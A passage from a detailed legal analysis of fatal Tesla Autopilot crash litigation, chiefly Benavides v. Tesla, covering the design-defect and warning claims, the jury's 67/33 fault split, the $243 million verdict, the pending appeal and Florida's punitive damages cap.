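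Huang also knew about this danger. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB found two earlier drives, on February 27 and March 19, in which Autosteer had pulled left at apparently the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the car within two seconds.

A jury could have used this history against either side. Tesla could have argued that Huang knew exactly where the software went wrong and had shown that an attentive driver could correct it in a third of the time available. His family could have argued that the fault was repeatable and therefore part of the design, and that Tesla's monitoring had allowed a driver who knew of the risk to stop paying attention.

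The NTSB gave two probable causes. Autopilot steered the car into the triangle because of its limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The agency also found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed by making it easier for him to become inattentive. Huang would most likely have survived, it concluded, if the crash cushion had been working. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it.

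The NTSB does not decide liability or assign percentages of fault, and federal law bars the parties to a damages suit from using its report as evidence.

Tesla settled with Huang's family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before trial. The family's case against the State of California over the condition of the highway went on to trial. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024) still had a line for Tesla's share of the fault, along with lines for Huang and Caltrans, the state transportation department. Before assigning those shares, jurors would have had to decide whether the Model X was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected when "used or misused" in a foreseeable way, and whether Huang had been negligent.

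The jurors appear to have answered "no" on whether Caltrans had known of the danger for long enough to protect against it, so they would have stopped at the third question on the verdict form. Caltrans workers had found the damaged cushion only three days before the crash. No jury, then, appears to have assigned Huang or Tesla a percentage of fault.

### What the driver's share costs

If a jury had reached those lines, California's rule of pure comparative fault would have reduced the Huang family's award by his percentage of fault. Suppose a crash costs a driver $10 million and a jury finds the driver 67 percent at fault and the manufacturer 33 percent, the shares a Miami jury assigned in the Key Largo case, where the plaintiffs were bystanders. The driver would receive $3.3 million under the pure rule, but nothing in a state that bars recovery by anyone more than 50 percent at fault.

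| Driver's share of fault | Award under pure comparative fault | Award where fault above 50 percent bars recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $6 million | $6 million |
| 50 percent | $5 million | $5 million |
| 51 percent | $4.9 million | Nothing |
| 67 percent | $3.3 million | Nothing |

At the threshold, one more percentage point of fault costs the driver $5 million. In a state with a bar, phone records can therefore defeat the claim even if the jury finds the car defective. In California the same records would reduce the award but not necessarily end the claim. The driver still recovers nothing from the manufacturer unless it sold a defective product. Hsu's jury found no defect, so her own share of fault did not affect the outcome.

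### The Arizona settlement and what secrecy hides

A pedestrian's claim does not have this weakness. In 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her at high speed. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver.

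Unlike Huang's family, Story's daughter did not have to explain why the person who died had failed to supervise the car. Tesla might have argued that Story was careless to stand on the highway, but the main dispute would have been between Tesla and the driver. The settlement became public in June 2026, and its terms are confidential. No court will decide how to divide the blame between a driver facing the sun and software that may not have recognized that its cameras were impaired. NHTSA has been investigating that possible defect since 2024. In crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras until just before the crash.

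Insurance Journal reported that Tesla has also reached confidential settlements in several other cases over deaths, and Tesla later settled *Mendoza v. Tesla*, another claim over a driver's death. These settlements probably distort the public record. Hsu's testimony was inconsistent, and Lee's passengers could not easily prove that Autopilot was on, but in Huang's case the car's data showed Autosteer turning toward the barrier. If Tesla tends to settle when the evidence against it is strong, its two California wins show little about how juries would divide fault in those cases.

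Even a published settlement amount would not show how the blame was divided. Suppose Tesla paid $2 million to settle the $10 million claim in the example above. Both sides might have been certain that a jury would find a defect and put 80 percent of the blame on the driver. Or they might have seen an even chance that the jury would find a defect, and expected it to put 60 percent of the blame on the driver if it did. Both forecasts make the claim worth $2 million on average. Tesla might also have paid extra to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or punitive damages.

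One of Tesla's offers did become public, because the parties argued over it after the Hsu trial. About a month before the trial, Tesla had offered Hsu $10,000 and agreed to waive its costs. In California, a plaintiff who turns down a reasonable formal offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay much more of the defendant's costs. Tesla asked for about $209,000 in expert fees. In the same tentative ruling, Rosen refused, because Hsu had already spent many times $10,000 on the case and Tesla must have known that she would not accept. He concluded that Tesla had made the offer only so that it could claim its costs if it won.

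## Benavides v. Tesla: why the manufacturer had to face a jury

Tesla could argue that a driver like Hsu had agreed to watch the road, but it could not argue this about the victims of the Key Largo crash, who were standing beside a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The estate also sued the driver, George McGee, and settled with him for an undisclosed sum, according to Marquette University Law School.

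Tesla asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge must read disputed evidence in the way that most favors the side opposing the request. On June 26, 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to end the two main claims, defective design and failure to warn. Her order therefore gives reasons a jury could blame Tesla, without deciding whether Tesla was to blame. That August, jurors found the company 33 percent responsible, and Bloom has since upheld the verdict, as Claims Journal (2026) reported.

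### The crash on Card Sound Road

McGee had owned his 2019 Model S for about three months. He drove it roughly 100 miles from Boca Raton to the Key Largo area two or three times a week, and he had bought the most advanced driver-assistance package because he thought it would help on that trip. Autopilot was on for 84 to 91 percent of his driving time.

On the night of April 25, 2019, McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with several curves and hardly any lighting. Pedestrians often use it, and vehicles often stop beside it. The stretch he was driving ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light.

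McGee had pressed the accelerator to override Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that type of road and was driving at 62 mph. The message that the cruise control would not brake appeared more than a mile before the crash, and Autopilot kept steering.

McGee was trying to book a flight by phone with American Airlines when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School. The Tesla ran the stop sign and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple. Stempel reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the impact allegedly threw Benavides Leon 75 feet. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He told the police that he had braked as soon as he sat up, but Bloom treated it as undisputed that he did not brake before impact.

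### How much time there was

At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second. McGee accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds.

Stopping takes much less than that. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 136 feet before the brakes come on. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 183 feet at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. The total is about 320 feet, so McGee could have looked at the floor for the first seven seconds of that clear view and still stopped before the intersection.

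Other distances in the case fit on the same scale. The 1,000 feet is measured to the intersection, and the rest to the Tahoe, just beyond it.

| Distance | Time at 62 mph | What happened, or could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | The intersection was in plain view |
| 525 feet | 5.8 seconds | Maximum range of the forward collision warning, according to Tesla's manual |
| 338 feet | 3.7 seconds | The car had detected the stop sign |
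| 320 feet | 3.5 seconds | Last point at which a driver could start to react and still stop |
| 183 feet | 2.0 seconds | Last point at which immediate braking could stop the car |
| 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert |

The 338-foot figure is an estimate that combines evidence from both sides. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, found from the car's video that the car had detected the stop sign from about 200 feet away. A reconstruction by Tesla's expert put the sign about 137 feet before the Tahoe.

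If the car had braked hard as soon as it detected the sign, it would have stopped with about 155 feet to spare. If it had sounded a warning instead, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped with only 18 feet to spare. Someone bent over with a hand on the floor would probably have taken longer to react. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, McGee would have hit the Tahoe at about 39 mph, with about 60 percent less energy than in the actual crash.

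The alert that did appear came too late to help. Even a driver who was already watching the screen and reacted within 1.5 seconds would have had only about 14 feet left to brake, and would have hit the Tahoe at about 60 mph. The plaintiffs therefore had to show what Tesla should have done earlier.

### Letting Autopilot run on the wrong road

Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, so Tesla tried to exclude the plaintiffs' two experts. Cummings specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, and Alan Moore is a forensic engineer who reconstructs crashes. A federal judge admits an expert's opinion if it rests on reliable methods and would help the jury, which then decides whether the opinion is right. Bloom let the experts testify to three design defects.

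One alleged defect was that drivers could use Autopilot outside its operational design domain. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, and told owners not to use it where pedestrians might be present. Card Sound Road had pedestrians, cross traffic and sharp curves, but the car let McGee turn on Autosteer there.

Moore argued that Tesla could easily have prevented this. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and its software already had a setting that made Autosteer unavailable. The 45 mph cap supports him, because the car had to recognize that it was not on a highway to apply the cap. Tesla also blocked Autosteer when a door was open or the driver's seatbelt was unfastened, so it did not leave every safety decision to the driver.

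Cummings added that the limit mattered because Autopilot effectively could not detect some obstacles off freeways and highways. According to the manual, Tesla had labeled only barriers on or near those roads for its vision software to recognize.

Tesla relied on the SAE guidance, under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use the system. It also said that only General Motors could restrict its system in this way in 2019, and that GM's Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom left the comparison to the jury. Following industry standards is evidence that a design is sound, but it is not conclusive. In Tesla's pending appeal, a business coalition supporting the company makes a similar argument, opposing any duty to adopt non-standard features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

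It is harder to show that the restriction would have prevented this crash. Moore admitted that it would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. He argued that a driver who had to steer for himself would have been more engaged. That seems likely on a dark road with curves, where a car going 62 mph soon leaves its lane if the driver lets go of the wheel. But people also reach for dropped phones in cars without driver assistance.

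### Twenty-three strikeouts

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla monitored drivers badly. In 2019 the car measured attention by torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School noted that some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but could get it back by shifting into Park and then into Drive.

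McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, about one per commute, and many were less than 10 minutes apart. He received a warning for inattention about every 10 miles. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back to Drive, and turned Autopilot on again, an average of 2.5 minutes later. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have caused another strikeout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

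Moore proposed a one-week lockout after each strikeout. Tesla objected that this rule would have changed when the strikeouts occurred, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom called the objection persuasive but admitted Moore's opinion, because an expert need not be certain. She reasoned that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful or, if he ignored it, he would much more likely have been locked out when he reached the intersection. Her reasoning omits a possibility that would have helped Tesla, which is that McGee could have become more careful and still dropped his phone.

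Moore also relied on what he called an empirical study, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners about lockouts. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but let Moore draw on the conversations as professional experience. Tesla had since introduced a seven-day suspension of its own, and Bloom thought the company would struggle to argue that it had done so without expecting any safety benefit.

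Cummings criticized the torque sensor and said that a camera watching the driver's face would have been more effective. Tesla argued that a slow hands-off alert could not have caused the crash, because the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs responded, and Bloom agreed, that this showed the problem, because a driver could satisfy the sensor while his head was down by the floor.

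### Detecting the SUV without braking

The third alleged defect was the car's failure to give a collision warning or brake in the last few seconds, even though it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at speeds up to 90 mph.

Tesla's explanation was that it had designed these systems to prevent a collision with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a stationary vehicle. Moore accepted that the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the Tesla's speed were among the likely reasons for the failure, and did not claim that the emergency braking should have activated. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the braking or the braking had failed on its own.

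These gaps did not defeat the claim, because Florida's consumer-expectations test does not require a plaintiff to show a better design. Evidence that an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to warn or brake was enough. Bloom observed that Tesla's decision not to design the car to react was exactly what Moore considered dangerous.

Tesla's public statements had also encouraged that expectation. In September 2016, Musk said the radar would make the car brake for anything dense, adding, "It actually doesn't matter what the object is." He also thought the braking probably worked better with Autopilot on. These statements are hard to reconcile with Tesla's later position that the car could not respond to the side of a parked SUV.

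Tesla wanted to prove that no 2019 car could have done better. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes-Benz S560, a Subaru Legacy and a Volvo S60 in three phases:

- In daylight, the cars approached the back of a dummy vehicle at 25 mph. Bloom excluded this phase because it was too unlike the crash.
- At night, drivers approached the side of a target at about 60 mph and swerved away at the last moment. Bloom allowed this phase.
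- At night, a robot drove at the same speed toward a black Tahoe behind a copy of the intersection's signs and lights. Bloom allowed this phase too.

Harrington had turned off the test cars' driver assistance. The tests were therefore fair only if McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's braking, which the two sides still disputed. They agreed that Autopilot stays on when the driver presses the pedal by 20 percent and that McGee had not pressed it further, so the system was engaged to some degree. Bloom left the dispute over braking to the jury.

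The tests were a stronger defense under the risk-utility standard, which asks whether a safer design was available, than under the consumer-expectations standard, because buyers can expect more than any manufacturer has yet achieved, particularly if the manufacturer has told them it is already possible.

### What the safety agencies had found

The plaintiffs also needed to show that McGee's inattention was a foreseeable result of the design, not just his own bad habit. Findings from two federal agencies helped them do so.

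After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB advised six carmakers to confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was engaged. Tesla, one of the six, did not respond. It therefore knew about two of the alleged defects before it sold McGee his car.

NHTSA was more reassuring at first. It closed an investigation it had opened in 2016 after finding no trend that pointed to a safety defect, and it mentioned the strikeout system as an improvement. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Still, the agency had examined the monitoring and decided that it did not need to look further, which counts in Tesla's favor when jurors ask how obvious the problem was in 2019.

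The agency later changed its view. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half for reasons such as inadequate data or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of a Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of the 211 were fatal. The investigators concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it by doing so much of the driving, while its controls did too little to keep them engaged. They found that this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse.

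NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was in view for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than 10 seconds in 19. McGee had a clear view for 11 seconds or more, so his crash resembles that last group.

Drivers on Autopilot repeatedly had long lapses of attention in this data, but the analysis covered only Teslas, so it cannot establish whether such lapses are more common than in ordinary cars. Cummings conceded that no specific study showed Autopilot drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers. McGee's log also lacks a comparison. Moore inferred from the strikeouts that McGee was probably more distracted on Autopilot, but a car issues strikeouts only when Autopilot is on, so there was no matching count for the miles he drove without it.

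Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023, including Model S cars from every model year since 2012. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company stated that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the vehicles to resolve the investigation. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off the highway, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not block Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road.

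Cummings thought the update would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been under suspension that day. But NHTSA soon doubted that the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced a new inquiry, prompted partly by 20 crashes after the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

Bloom could consider all this when deciding whether to hold a trial, but she limited what the jurors could see. Her ruling of July 13, 2025, summarized by the legal research service Midpage (2025), allowed evidence about three other Tesla crashes. She excluded larger collections, including one of 229 incidents, because the plaintiffs had not given enough detail to show that the crashes were similar. She allowed NHTSA's reports and the NTSB's factual reports, but not the reports containing the NTSB's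 conclusions and recommendations.

### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla mainly argued that McGee was the sole proximate cause. He had admitted that he looked away, that the signs were visible and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He also knew that responding to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. Even Moore agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so. At 62 mph, a car travels about 455 feet in five seconds, comfortably more than he needed to stop.

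Bloom answered that a crash can have several proximate causes, and that McGee's admission that he was careless did not make him the only cause, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She found enough evidence for a jury to find that the design had led drivers in general, and McGee in particular, to become complacent.

Her answer is convincing, though limited. The point about the last five seconds compares McGee and Tesla at a moment when only McGee could act. Tesla had made its choices much earlier, when it decided which roads to allow Autopilot on and how easily a driver could cancel a strikeout. If those choices helped lead McGee to think he could look away, they remained a cause of the crash even though he had the last chance to prevent it. The last five seconds are better evidence of how large his share of the fault should be than of whether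 Tesla was also at fault.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is the claim that McGee would have behaved differently in a car without these defects. Cummings conceded that it was speculative whether McGee would have used his phone near the intersection without Autopilot. Bloom accepted that no design could guarantee that he would leave the phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that he would have used it anyway to reach a jury. McGee's reliance on Autopilot, his repeated strikeouts and the experts' opinions were enough for jurors to find that a defect had probably been a substantial factor in the crash.

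### Which danger had to be obvious

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows that driving without paying attention is dangerous. If that had been the right description of the danger, the failure-to-warn claim would have failed.

Bloom thought that Tesla had described the wrong danger. For her, the issue was whether it was obvious that a driver could not safely rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She decided that reasonable people could differ on this, pointing to the name "Autopilot" and to Musk's claim that cars using it were already safer than human drivers.

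Bloom overstated the strength of one piece of evidence, a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany. In it, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 percent, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. She called this a significant number, but most of those surveyed did not think so. The survey is not very informative either way, because a driver may know that a car isn't self-driving and still expect it to brake for a parked SUV.

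McGee seems to have been a driver of that kind. He knew that the Model S was not self-driving and would not stop for signs or traffic lights. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to take over. A jury could therefore find that he understood he was responsible for driving but not how dangerous it was to rely on Autopilot.

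McGee's beliefs mattered to only some of the issues. Whether the danger was obvious depended on what a reasonable person would have recognized, and whether the design was defective depended on what an ordinary consumer would have expected, so his own opinion could not settle either question. His beliefs did matter to whether he already knew of the danger and whether a better warning or stricter monitoring would have changed what he did. If jurors had decided that he fully understood Autopilot's limits, the failure-to-warn claim would have been much weaker, but they could still have found the design defective.

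The plaintiffs also had to show that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Bloom had treated the on-screen messages as instructions rather than warnings, so Tesla relied on the manual. It stated that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, and that above 50 mph it might not brake for an object only partly in the lane. That comes close to describing this crash. Bloom remarked that the manual's warnings appeared accurate and clear, but she did not decide whether they were adequate.

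McGee had never read the manual, so the plaintiffs had to show that this was Tesla's fault. Cummings said that the manual was difficult to use on the touchscreen and that McGee hadn't realized he could open it there. Bloom left this question to the jury too, but it looks like the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. McGee knew that the car had a manual and testified that he had never looked at it, so the difficulty of searching it can hardly be why he didn't read it.

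Cummings could also testify that Tesla trained its customers badly. McGee had received no training, and Tesla's experts acknowledged that drivers learned the system mainly by trial and error. Bloom excluded a similar opinion from Moore because he had not explained what training was missing or how it would have helped. She also barred him from testifying that it was risky to give the public "beta" software, meaning software still in development, because he had not explained what Tesla meant by "beta."

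### The claims that ended, and the one for punishment

Bloom dismissed two claims before trial. One alleged a manufacturing defect, but nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs asked her to wait, arguing that experts had not yet settled whether mistakes in developing artificial intelligence count as design or manufacturing defects, but she refused. The jurors, unlike those in the Lee trial, would therefore consider how Tesla had designed Autopilot for every owner.

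The other dismissed claim, negligent misrepresentation, failed because the victims themselves had not relied on Tesla's statements. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's reliance was enough, citing a U.S. Supreme Court decision about mail fraud, but Bloom held that Florida law clearly required the victims' own reliance.

The judge allowed the claim for punitive damages to go ahead. In a Florida case over a defective car, the plaintiff must show a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla cited *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court blocked punitive damages in another Autopilot case. That court found Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and in line with industry and regulatory standards.

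Bloom did not think *Banner* settled the matter, because the appeals court had ruled at an earlier stage and on a less developed record. The record before her included the NTSB's advice to Tesla and evidence that other manufacturers restricted their systems and that Tesla could have done the same. She concluded that even without the 2023 recall, which Tesla said was inadmissible, a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life in order to develop its product and increase its profits.

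## Benavides v. Tesla: how the damages were divided, and the appeal

In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67 percent of the blame for the Key Largo crash on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla owes about $243 million, of which $43 million is its one-third share of the plaintiffs' losses and $200 million is punitive damages, which the jury awarded against Tesla alone.

The jury valued the losses at $129 million. It put Angulo's at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million together, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The whole sum was for non-economic harm, such as pain and grief, and none of it was for medical bills or lost wages. The motion that Tesla (2025) filed after the trial gives the amounts for each person, from which McGee's share follows by subtraction:

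| Claimant | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's 33 percent | McGee's 67 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| One parent | $35 million | $11.55 million | $23.45 million |
| Other parent | $24 million | $7.92 million | $16.08 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for $109 million, and Tesla argued that emotion must have led the jury to award $20 million more. But the jury gave one parent $1 million less than the lawyers had requested.

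### Who pays McGee's share

Tesla does not have to pay any of McGee's $86 million share. Florida's comparative fault statute (Florida Senate, *Comparative fault*, 2025) requires courts to enter judgment against each party for its own percentage of fault, and expressly covers product liability claims. Joint and several liability would have let the plaintiffs collect the whole $129 million from Tesla, but Florida allows it only in a few kinds of lawsuit, such as those over intentional wrongs, according to the law firm Hawkins Parnell & Young's *How Settlement Credits Work*.

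Although McGee had already settled, the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. A Florida defendant may ask the jury to assign fault to a nonparty if it names that person in time and proves at trial that the person was at fault. McGee had admitted that he wasn't looking, so Tesla had little trouble proving his fault. Each percentage point the jury assigned to him reduced Tesla's share by $1.29 million.

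The rest of the plaintiffs' compensation has to come from their settlement with McGee. Nobody has disclosed its amount, but few private motorists or their insurers could pay anything close to $86 million. The punitive damages would more than make up the shortfall if the appeals court upholds them. Otherwise, the plaintiffs will probably receive well under half of the losses the jury found.

Florida now also bars recovery by anyone more than 50 percent at fault for their own harm, so an injured driver with McGee's share would receive nothing from the manufacturer.

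### The order upholding the verdict

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It repeated its case on liability and complained that she had let the jury hear about other Autopilot crashes, Musk's statements and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car.

The complaint about the data was the most serious. Bloom had found before trial that Tesla had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. She still let the jury hear about the matter, but later ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages, because nothing Tesla did with the data after the crash could have caused the injuries. Tesla said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the jurors in closing that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". The motion includes a transcript of a Bloomberg podcast in which Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert, said she thought the jurors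 had understood that the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. She was a witness and not a juror, so this was only her impression, but it matches what Tesla said had gone wrong.

That October, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations because the company had told the plaintiffs that crash data did not exist and an independent researcher had then recovered it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Hanson Bridgett reported that the court had also rebuked the plaintiffs' lawyers for quoting Musk out of context, in a way it called "misleading" and "manipulative".

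The plaintiffs' lawyers said the motion repeated arguments that the court had already rejected, according to Expert Institute. In an order made public on February 20, 2026, Bloom held that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She was reviewing her own rulings, however, and the appeal will be the first time other judges consider them.

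### The appeal over liability

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) on behalf of itself, the American Tort Reform Association, the technology trade group NetChoice and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members sell car and business insurance. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and there appears to have been no hearing or ruling since.

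The Chamber mainly argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law requires a jury to judge a design by the "state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber says this rules out faulting a 2019 car for lacking location limits on Autopilot, a camera watching the driver, or automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It warns that jurors cannot easily forget what has become normal since, and gives the example of seat belts. The three-point belt dates from 1959, and by 1968 belts were compulsory in every new American car.

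The argument is strong against the braking theory. Tesla says that no car in the world could then brake automatically for an object off the road, and Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, did not claim that the emergency braking should have activated. The argument is much weaker against the other two theories. The statute refers to what engineers knew, which is broader than what carmakers were selling, and General Motors was already restricting its system to certain roads. Tesla stresses in its motion that no 2019 car had all the missing features, but the plaintiffs needed only one that would probably have prevented the crash. A longer lockout after a strikeout, for example, needed no new sensor.

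The Chamber also says McGee overrode every safety feature in the car, but both sides had accepted before trial that Autopilot was still partly engaged.

The Chamber argues that ordinary buyers could not have expected these features because few cars had them, and that buyers knew the driver had to stay ready to intervene. But the consumer-expectations test is about how safely a product performs, and a buyer can expect a car to avoid a parked SUV without knowing which sensor would do it. Musk's 2016 remarks about radar, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited when it sent the case to trial, had encouraged that expectation. Tesla replies that his statements at trial were about future cars, but that is hard to say of the radar remarks.

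The Chamber's stronger argument is that safety features can create new dangers. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. This is a good reason not to require such braking. The Chamber does not identify a similar danger in locking out a driver who has repeatedly ignored warnings.

The Chamber's broadest objection is to the incentive the verdict creates. The plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot need a driver-monitoring camera, so a company could reduce its liability by selling no driver assistance at all. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax". The objection has some merit, particularly if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. But the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot itself made McGee more willing to look away, and a car without Autopilot does not create that risk. A manufacturer can also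 respond by restricting the feature, which is cheaper than abandoning it.

The dispute over warnings is still about which danger had to be obvious. The Chamber says that everyone knows the danger of speeding through a stop sign while feeling for a phone, and that no one would expect a car without Autopilot to carry a warning about it. It cites a Florida appeal in which the court threw out a jury's verdict for a man who fell from a nine-foot piece of equipment, because the danger of falling was obvious. But that man could see how high he was standing, while McGee could not see what Autopilot would fail to brake for. The Chamber adds that more warnings would only teach people to ignore them. That is plausible, but it undercuts Tesla's reliance on the warnings it gave.

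Tesla contends that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury wasn't supported by sufficient evidence, since the jurors may have relied on that one. The warning claim is vulnerable because McGee never opened the manual. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts Tesla's rule and rejects the warning claim, Tesla could get a new trial even if the design claim is sound.

### Whether Tesla should be punished at all

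To win punitive damages in Florida, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a heavier burden than the ordinary "more likely than not". Tesla and the Chamber argue that a company that follows industry standards cannot have been that reckless, and they cite *Banner*, the 2025 Florida decision that blocked punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Federal courts applying state law must normally follow the state's appeals courts unless they have persuasive reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

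Bloom had distinguished *Banner* before trial because she had a fuller record. According to Tesla, much of that record then dropped out of the case. She excluded the NTSB's conclusions from the trial and ruled that neither the data handling nor the company's marketing could support punitive damages. That left how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier crashes.

The plaintiffs' argument about development relied on testimony by Tesla's corporate representative, Akshay Phatak, which they said showed that Tesla had not studied whether drivers complied with the system's demands or how much time they needed to react. Tesla answered that Phatak had also confirmed studies of drivers' awareness of their surroundings, and that another witness had described testing in several stages. It said that, at most, experts disagreed about whether it had done enough.

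This is probably Tesla's best ground for appeal, because *Banner* concerned the same product and much the same accusation. But Tesla's own systems had recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts, and a jury could regard leaving his access almost unrestricted as worse than a disagreement among experts. Tesla's compliance with SAE guidance also helps it less than it seems to, because the guidance does not certify any particular way of monitoring drivers as safe.

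The defense law firm WSHB thinks the marketing evidence inflamed the jury and the $200 million in punitive damages shows it. If WSHB is right, and so is Tesla's account of Bloom's ruling, the jurors may have punished the company partly for marketing that should not have counted.

### How large the punishment may be

Even if Tesla deserved punitive damages, Florida limits the amount. Florida Senate's *Punitive damages; limitation* (2013) sets the usual maximum at the greater of $500,000 and three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto". The limit rises to four times compensatory damages if greed was the only motive and managers knew injury was highly likely, and there is no limit if the defendant meant to hurt the claimant. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs gave up any attempt to prove either exception. The law also forbids telling jurors about the cap,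 so they chose $200 million without knowing it existed.

The parties disagree about which figure to multiply by three. Bloom used the full $129 million, the Chamber reports, which gives a ceiling of $387 million and leaves the award untouched. Tesla would use its own share:

3 × $42.57 million = $127.71 million

Adding the compensatory damages brings Tesla's bill to $170.28 million, about $72 million less than the judgment.

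Tesla's reading fits the wording better, because the plaintiffs are "entitled" to only 33 percent of the $129 million from Tesla under the judgment. An older version of the law, quoted in a Florida Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, referred to damages awarded "by the trier of fact", meaning the jury. The legislature has since removed those words, which makes it harder to argue that the jury's unreduced figure still governs.

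Tesla also cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared $16 million in punitive damages with the $150,000 in compensation that the tobacco company owed after a 50 percent reduction for fault. Tesla concedes that the court did not expressly decide how the cap works. The Chamber offers a hypothetical in which a defendant only 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but, on Bloom's reading, could owe $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla's reading can also produce odd results. If the jury had found McGee 90 percent at fault, the cap would have fallen to $38.7 million, even though Tesla's conduct would have been the same.

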